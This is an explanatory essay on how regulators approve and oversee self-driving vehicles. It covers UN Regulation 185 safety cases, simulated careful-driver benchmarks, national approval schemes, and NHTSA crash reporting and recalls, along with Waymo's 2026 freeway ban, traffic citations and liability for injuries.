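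Under both texts, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning the company's own arrangements for finding and dealing with dangers from the first design to the last year of service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. At Waymo, for instance, they could ask who tests each new software release around a stopped school bus.

The maker also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the car can stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road. The argument would be that it detects people from further away than its stopping distance, and the evidence would be measurements of both distances. Under Regulation 185 the approval authority reviews the safety case.

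The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. If a simulated car stops in 12 metres and the real one needs 15, some near misses in the simulator would be collisions on the road.

Finally, the maker has to monitor its vehicles in service, and each vehicle has to record safety-related data. In May the drafters proposed an amendment that, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, set the period for camera images as seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Such images could help settle whether the girl in Santa Monica was visible before she stepped out.

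### Why there is no numerical pass mark

The UN texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but don't quantify that standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, and a test that suits a city taxi would miss most of what can go wrong with a motorway lorry. A fixed list of tests also encourages engineers to tune the vehicle to those tests.

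Britain considered including a numerical target in its rules, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) explains that pilot fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results, that risk varies between types of road, and that some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the vehicles have driven far.

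As a rough example, suppose a small pilot fleet has 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. They would cover 730,000 miles in a year. At the American city rate used earlier, 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, average human drivers would have about 2.8 injury crashes over that distance, and about 6% of the time they would have none. So even if the fleet had no injury crashes all year, the result would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

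Near misses are more common than crashes, so regulators may be able to use them sooner. In October the European Commission presented research, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When events were ranked by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a crash was rated more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is promising, but it doesn't yet show that the measure would predict how often an automated fleet will crash.

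Without a numerical standard, two authorities could judge the same car differently. Because the countries applying Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, a maker has some reason to apply to the more lenient authority.

### A careful driver made of numbers

Regulators can make the human standard precise by simulating a driver and seeing which crashes that driver would avoid. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes two such driver models as guidance. The company Waymo has its own model, called NIEON.

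The simpler of the two models, which might be called the threshold model, tracks how far a car in the next lane strays from the centre of that lane. Once the car strays more than 0.375 metres, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

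Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower than the car behind. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the simulated driver's 1.15-second delay, and by about 9.5 more while the driver brakes to match speeds. If the gap was less than about 21 metres when the car began to stray from its lane, the simulated driver crashes, and the collision counts as one a human could not have prevented.

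The other model uses "fuzzy" logic. It predicts both cars' paths, brakes gently if they might meet, and brakes harder as a collision becomes more likely, instead of waiting for the danger to reach a fixed threshold.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from the same American recordings that Engström and colleagues used. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers simulated each event without the driver's braking and let each model respond instead.

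| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-crashes in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The threshold model crashed when the other car moved across quickly, because the model ignores sideways speed and has a fixed response time. In the earlier example, a driver who braked half a second sooner would have needed a gap of only 16 metres to avoid a crash. Under the threshold model, a crash at a gap between 16 and 21 metres would be excused, even though a typical driver in the study would have avoided it.

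The fuzzy model has the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver did, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. A regulator who relied on it might blame an automated car for a crash that no careful human driver could have prevented.

The sample has limits. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, all were driving in the United States, and the researchers left out drivers who had swerved instead of braking. They also chose only near-crashes, so every driver in the comparison had avoided a crash. But only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so excluding them probably matters little. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were about average or slightly worse, which makes it harder to defend a "careful" model that brakes later than those drivers did.

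### Judging how the vehicle behaves

Regulators can instead ask whether the vehicle drives as a careful person would, both before and during an emergency. On 31 May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determined and applied the human standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach, and would have to account for national differences. A July revision added that neither approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them.

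Combining them is sensible, because a machine can pass one test and fail the other. For example, suppose an automated car is doing 116 km/h on a motorway, and a car in the next lane is closing on a lorry doing 80 km/h. That car slows to 80 km/h and pulls out 15 metres ahead of the automated car. The threshold model would crash. A machine that starts braking after 0.3 seconds would close only about 12.5 metres of the gap before matching the other car's speed, so it would pass easily with 2.5 metres to spare.

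A driving examiner would be less impressed. The other driver was running out of road behind the lorry and was likely to pull out, so a careful driver would have slowed down several seconds earlier. The automated vehicle made up for poor anticipation by reacting quickly and braking hard, which forced the driver behind it to brake hard too. This would count against the vehicle under Britain's draft principles, which call for it to respond to hazards "proactively".

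Conversely, a vehicle might anticipate well and leave generous gaps throughout an hour's assessment in which no other vehicle cuts in suddenly, but respond too slowly when one does later.

Authorities have started to borrow from human driving tests. According to the Department for Transport, Britain's driving-test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for automated vehicles, and intend to use it first in commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch authority, RDW, is considering holding lane-keeping systems to the standard of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

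An automated vehicle can pass an examination of this kind and then drive differently after a software update. A person who stops properly for one school bus will probably stop for the next, even on another day, but Waymo's vehicles changed their behaviour around buses overnight when the company installed a new software release.

The UN forum expects to vote in March 2027 on the guidance for Regulation 185's central standard, so the regulation may take effect some weeks before the guidance is agreed. The guidance won't be binding, and a proposed introduction to it states that its examples are not exhaustive, definitive or compulsory.

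### Routes to the road in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has allowed makers to sell driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022, once an approval authority has assessed the automated driving system. Under the small-series scheme, a maker may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the EU. At that rate, registering a fleet the size of Waymo's would take nearly three years if the vehicles were all one type. In March 2026 the European Commission removed the limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system.

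The parking rules are unusually specific. Testers place an object in the car's path behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the parking space, and the car has to stop for it. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for further scenarios.

Under these rules, the manufacturer specifies the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". A manufacturer whose sensors miss a crawling toddler could therefore propose a larger object. The duty to avoid every collision in the car's path would still protect the toddler in law. But the approval authority should choose the test object, because otherwise the test may confirm only that the system detects what the manufacturer already knows it can detect.

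In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second requirement after type approval. The transport secretary must authorise the vehicle, which has to be able to drive itself safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide this decision but is not yet in force. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. Consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

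The draft sets out ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, adapting to weather and interacting safely with the emergency services. The sixth, which is the most relevant to how a planner divides risk, is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that protected its passengers by shifting risk onto cyclists would therefore do badly on this principle even if total injuries fell. Under another principle, human data used for comparison should come from places like those where the vehicle will drive, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This would answer much of Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy's complaint that machines are compared with drunk drivers.

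China helped write the UN texts but has its own rules. Its representative said in January that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system. A manufacturer could probably reuse much of a safety case prepared for Europe, but would still have to meet China's extra provisions.

### The United States and the Cybercab

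American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which is easier for a rule about mirrors than for a requirement to argue that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American officials expect.

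Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that the next day NHTSA said it was examining whether the cars fully complied with federal rules, since they have no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. These rules cover equipment, so whether a car complies with them does not show how well it drives.

The order also differs from Europe's, where the authority asks its questions before granting type approval. Tesla was already carrying passengers when NHTSA began its examination, and by December the company was running Cybercabs in two cities.

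There is a reasonable case for the American approach, in which companies certify their own vehicles and the regulator steps in later. Waymo built the safety record described earlier under this system, and a limit of 1,500 registrations a year would have slowed it down. But the system depends on the regulator acting quickly, for example through recalls, once a problem appears, and it leaves the public to find some of the problems.

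A maker whose design doesn't fit the old standards can ask for an exemption. The industry has long seen this process as a roadblock, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). In July NHTSA asked for comments on its interim guidance on exemptions for commercial deployment, set out in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It later extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the carmakers' association. The UN forum dealt with the same problem by amending about 90 existing regulations to also suit vehicles without ordinary controls.

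In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In June, Covington still described such federal frameworks as proposals. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment. The agency is taking comments on the guidance until the end of July 2027.

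### Objections

American licensing officials support the UN approach but want more outside scrutiny. Their association, AAMVA (2026), asks NHTSA to require makers to submit safety cases for advance approval, to have independent experts review them, and to publish summaries that leave out trade secrets. An authority already reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, so the request matters most in the United States, where no authority has to review it. Advance approval would be a large change to self-certification, while published summaries would be a smaller one that would let a city see what a company claims before its cars arrive.

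AAMVA also wants an explicit duty to obey local traffic law, and a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones and roadworks. The UN texts already require compliance with traffic law, but Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed construction zones show that a general duty doesn't guarantee that the software will interpret a particular sign or barrier correctly. The officials also suggested a standard outward sign that the ADS is driving, and Japan proposed a marker lamp in October. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported some way of telling from outside whether a car was driving itself.

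Makers mostly welcome the UN rules but complain about duplication. In September, carmakers' and suppliers' associations objected to a proposal that the same authority should both certify a company's management systems and approve its vehicles. A company that used several authorities would have to get the same system certified two or three times. The associations want authorities to be able to accept each other's certificates. That would save work, but an authority that has audited a company itself is probably better able to notice omissions in the company's safety case.

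In Britain, the argument is about how high to set the standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics think this is too low for machines that never tire, while industry respondents say nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. The Department for Transport sides with industry, arguing that a careful driver is already better than an average one and that stricter rules would delay the benefits. This is a fair defence of the standard. The department's inference that vehicles which show careful behaviour at authorisation will make the roads safer overall is less convincing, because a short assessment can miss the rare faults that cause injuries.

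The European Transport Safety Council and the four countries that want stricter handover tests also warned that the rules could be read as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever the user asks for one. A passenger who wakes up and presses the button might then get control of a moving car. They want the car to check first that the person is available to drive. A new expert group first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver amendments.

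Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions match no requirement. Where instructions are missing, each authority has to devise its own check, and these checks may differ.

### Which decisional limitations a safety case would reveal

A safety case starts from a list of hazards, so it is best at exposing limitations that someone has thought to look for. It would probably have exposed the one in Uber's software, which assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crossing. Regulators audit whether a maker has covered reasonably foreseeable situations, and people cross roads away from crossings every day. A reviewer who asked for evidence that the software could handle this would have found none.

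Waymo's school-bus fault would have been harder to find. A stopped bus would certainly have been on the list, and the evidence would have looked good before August 2025, but the new release made that evidence out of date. Many of the cars stopped correctly and then moved off, so even a repeated test would have recorded a pass if the simulation ended when the car stopped.

Some limitations could pass a careful review because they don't make the total risk unreasonable. A car that passes cyclists closely and one that passes them wide might both be acceptably safe overall. To see the difference, a reviewer would need the risk broken down by type of road user. Britain's sixth principle gives an authority good reason to request that breakdown. The case of the child with the football also needs specific evidence. If a maker claims its car takes extra care around children, testers can put a child-sized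 dummy and an adult-sized one at the same kerb and compare the car's speed past each.

Learned driving policies are harder to review because they may have no list of categories to read. In October Japan told the UN experts that when a system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, it is hard to see why a vehicle did something, to reproduce it or to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed working out these issues before deciding on any special requirements. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies choose training data, test models and control changes to them, which would let makers update a model without a new approval each time. Such an audit could show that the training recordings contain few children, but testers would still need track tests to find out what the network had learned from them.

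No hazard list is likely to include every combination of events, such as the second car and the mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise collision. Under the UN texts, approval is therefore provisional in practice. A maker has to investigate what goes wrong on the road, report it to the authority and revise its hazard list based on what it learns.

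## What regulators do once vehicles are on the road

American regulators approve very little in advance, so they rely on finding faults after vehicles enter service. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can demand crash reports, investigate and oversee recalls. States can limit where the vehicles drive or stop them driving altogether.

### Reporting crashes

NHTSA learns about many crashes through a standing order first issued in 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in March 2026. These companies must report a crash if it happened on a public road and the ADS or driver assistance was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

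The company must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the vehicle hit someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. An ADS crash must also be reported within five days if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle.

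NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold when it amended the order in 2025. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had no crashes, and repeated updates from those with nothing new to report. In March 2026 it proposed keeping the amended order for three more years, and estimated that companies would have to report about 5,425 ADS crashes a year. By May it was asking the White House budget office to reinstate its permission to collect the reports, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). That wording suggests the previous permission had lapsed. An American agency generally can't penalise a company for ignoring an information request that lacks current permission.

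Most of these cuts look harmless, but the threshold removes some useful evidence. If a driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. Small collisions like this might be the first sign that a car tends to stop in odd places.

A much larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or drives through a closed construction site without hitting anything, the order does not require a report. Regulators have had to learn about such events from school cameras, police, videos on social media and the companies themselves.

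The UN duty to monitor vehicles in service also covers some failures that don't cause a crash. Manufacturers report these to the authority that approved the vehicle, which can require a correction or withdraw its approval. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. Neither duty applies in the United States.

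### From investigation to recall

An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff send the company questions and examine complaints and crash reports. If they still suspect a defect, they can move to an engineering analysis, which may include testing. NHTSA can eventually order a recall, and the company can contest the order in court. Most companies recall their vehicles before NHTSA issues an order.

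Once a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones is an example. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times in April. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In the Bay Area cases, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

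Waymo took its cars off freeways while it looked for the cause. Its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

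In an ordinary recall, the maker writes to owners, dealers replace a part, and the maker counts the repaired cars. Many owners never respond. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can update every car in two weeks and confirm it has. But installing the new software doesn't show that it fixes the problem, and NHTSA doesn't normally test a remedy before the company installs it. If the problem continues, the agency can open a recall query, as it did over the school buses almost a year after Waymo finished that update.

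### Waymo's autumn on the freeways

The construction-zone update didn't solve the problem for long. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one of the most serious, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

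The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a highway patrol car joins the freeway with its lights on and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he thought the officer probably didn't want to be overtaken.

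The Waymo tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. This is a clear example of a decisional limitation. The car may well have recognised a police vehicle, but no sign or barrier marked the road as closed. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied to a roadblock on an open freeway.

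California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated vehicles, changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to ban driverless trips on all the state's freeways, and announced the ban six days later. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026), the department found that these trips posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the cars kept doing so despite earlier restrictions and corrective action.

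Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it used them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

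On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision and concerned junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver told to wait will normally keep waiting when a van passes in front of the officer, but the Waymo seems to have stopped acting on the instruction when it could no longer see the officer.

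Waymo finished updating its software for hand signals on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. No independent test of that update appears to have been published. Waymo had no remedy for the other fault, involving closed lanes, when it filed, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one. Its cars are staying off freeways until the remedy is ready.

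### Taking a road type away

The ban removes freeways from the operational design domain. Waymo can exclude freeways from its driverless cars' routes before anyone knows why the car misread the cones. The ban is also easy to check, because anyone who sees an empty Waymo on a freeway knows that the limit has failed. In October 2025, a routing error put one on US 101. Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go.

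Freeways are a good candidate for this treatment because a car that can't determine what to do has little time to get help there. On a shopping street, it can stop and contact a remote assistant. At 65 mph, it would travel about 870 metres during a 30-second exchange, and stopping in the lane to wait could cause a crash.

Restricting where vehicles operate works less well when the situations they fail to understand aren't tied to a particular kind of road. Waymo's flood recall in May 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an April incident on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the scope of its operations (*Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026). But later in May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme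 weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reports. Hand signals are even harder to address this way, since an officer may direct traffic at any junction.

The limit on freeway rides makes passengers' trips longer. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that trips along the peninsula south of San Francisco took 45 minutes to over an hour before Waymo could use freeways.

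The ban may also make some trips less safe. Suppose a 20-mile freeway trip becomes 20 miles on city streets. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a million such trips would involve about 13 injury crashes. If its freeway rate were half as high (an invented figure), the ban would add six or seven. But a car entering a work zone at speed could kill several people at once. The ban still seems justified, because nobody can yet estimate that danger well and the road workers never agreed to it. The longer it lasts, though, the more crashes the extra miles on city streets could cause.

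The DMV can lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, the company has to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the department has set no timetable.

Cruise lost both its California deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator after the 2023 dragging, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials temporarily bar automated vehicles from an area. Any vehicle already inside has to leave, and a company may have its permit restricted or suspended if its vehicles fail to comply.

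### Tickets for a car with no driver

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but couldn't ticket it because there was no driver to name. The state's DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Police can now cite the company for a moving violation even when the vehicle has no human driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The underlying law, Assembly Bill 1777, introduced these citations in July.

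A citation doesn't change anything in the vehicle. It is useful mainly as a record of violations that caused no crash, which the federal order doesn't cover. The record is incomplete because it depends on an officer being there.

Human drivers often risk losing their licence if they are ticketed for several offences. This penalty is hard to apply to a fleet, which drives far more than any one person. Waymo received 12 school bus citations in about seven weeks, when its cars were driving some two million miles a week. Most people would lose their licence after twelve such tickets, but Waymo's rate was one ticket per 1.2 million miles, or about 150 years of driving for someone who covers 13,000 kilometres a year. A regulator would need to count violations per mile or, better, per school bus encountered. It should also treat repeated tickets for the same mistake as evidence of a fault shared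 across the fleet.

### Who pays for a bad judgement

Fines and recalls don't compensate anyone who gets hurt. If a robotaxi stops for a police officer, loses sight of the officer behind a van, moves off and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist has no careless driver to sue.

In Britain, the cyclist would claim from the vehicle's insurer, which must pay under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The cyclist doesn't have to show that the software was defective, but the payment may be lower if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the vehicle drove itself. The company behind the vehicle faces fines or loss of authorisation instead, and commits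 a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information.

German law reaches a similar result through the vehicle's keeper, who for a robotaxi would normally be the operator. The keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody was at fault, except in cases of force majeure. Liability for automated driving is capped at €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one crash, twice the usual limit. The keeper or its insurer can try to recover the money from the maker. New EU rules on defective products should make that easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly cover software and allow a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

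In the United States, the injured cyclist's claim depends on state law. The cyclist could argue that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. If the claim is that the design was defective, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative was available. That could mean paying experts to examine the software, which may cost more than the cyclist could recover for a broken leg. If the driving policy was learned, the experts may not be able to identify an alternative.

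Koopman, the safety specialist, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose a simpler test. Courts would hold the "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay if the computer breached it. The cyclist would need to show only that the car drove off against an officer's instruction, which would be careless if a person did it. A jury could judge that without seeing any code. For cars that hand control to a human, Koopman and Widen would keep the computer responsible for at least ten seconds after it prompts the person to take over. Ten seconds is a useful minimum, though some of Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers needed 25 seconds to take over.

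Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, would give more weight to the fleet's overall record. He thinks a maker whose vehicles are at least twice as safe as human-driven ones should generally have met its duty to make the driving reasonably safe. Otherwise, lawsuits over individual mistakes might delay a technology that saves lives. But a human driver with a clean thirty-year record still has to pay for running a red light, and it isn't obvious why a company should get better terms. Compensation needn't be prohibitively expensive either. If a quarter of Waymo's injury crashes were its fault and each cost $200,000 (both figures are invented), compensation would be about 3 cents a mile.

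A human standard can also be too lenient. According to Exponent, the Cruise robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian, but a human driver probably couldn't have. Under Koopman and Widen's test alone, Cruise might owe a great deal for the dragging but nothing for the impact. Claims for defective products should therefore remain available alongside that test. Another advantage of the British and German approach is that an injured person doesn't have to argue about what a careful driver would have done. Koopman and Widen's proposal is probably easier to adopt in America, though, because courts there already routinely decide such questions about human drivers.

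### Faulty parts and faulty judgement

The recall system dates from a time when most defects were in parts. The federal form has spaces for a component's part number, its supplier, the cause of the defect and the estimated percentage of vehicles that have it. For the construction-zone recall, Waymo entered 100% for the percentage and left the other three spaces blank.

A bad brake hose stays fixed once a mechanic has replaced it. Waymo's recent recalls show that judgement is harder to repair.

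| Recall | Vehicles | Action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Update finished 17 November 2025 | More violations, and a federal query in November 2026 |
| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Narrower operations while Waymo developed a remedy | Service suspended in four cities later that month |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Update finished 29 June | Cars entering closed lanes again from October |
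| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeways; remedy unfinished | Ban still in force at the end of November |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished 6 November | Too early to judge |

Central updates let Waymo correct thousands of cars before most human drivers would have read a recall letter. They can also spread mistakes just as quickly, as happened when a new release caused the school bus fault. A regulator that learns of a problem months later may be investigating software that no car still uses. Lawsuits take even longer, and the Key Largo verdict came six years after the crash.

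A quiet period after an update isn't strong evidence that it worked, either. Waymo's count of closed-lane incidents begins on 1 October, more than three months after its cars returned to freeways. If there were none before that, the June update would have looked like a success all summer. Waymo then counted 11 incidents in 40 days. A new release, more freeway driving or a different kind of closure could each explain the change, and the regulator would need to know which.

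California's condition for lifting its ban suits this kind of fault better than a recall does, because the company has to demonstrate how the cars behave, not just that they have new software. The DMV could ask Waymo to drive past real closures with a specialist behind the wheel and count the mistakes. If the cars handled 300 separate closures without a mistake, the department could be 95% confident that they would fail at fewer than 1 in 100. That may not be good enough, because a hypothetical fleet that met 100 closures a day could still enter one every day. Showing that it would do so less than once a month would take about 9,000 closures without a mistake. Waymo would have to supply much of that evidence from simulation, and repeat at least some of the tests whenever a new release changed how the cars respond to cones, signs or police.
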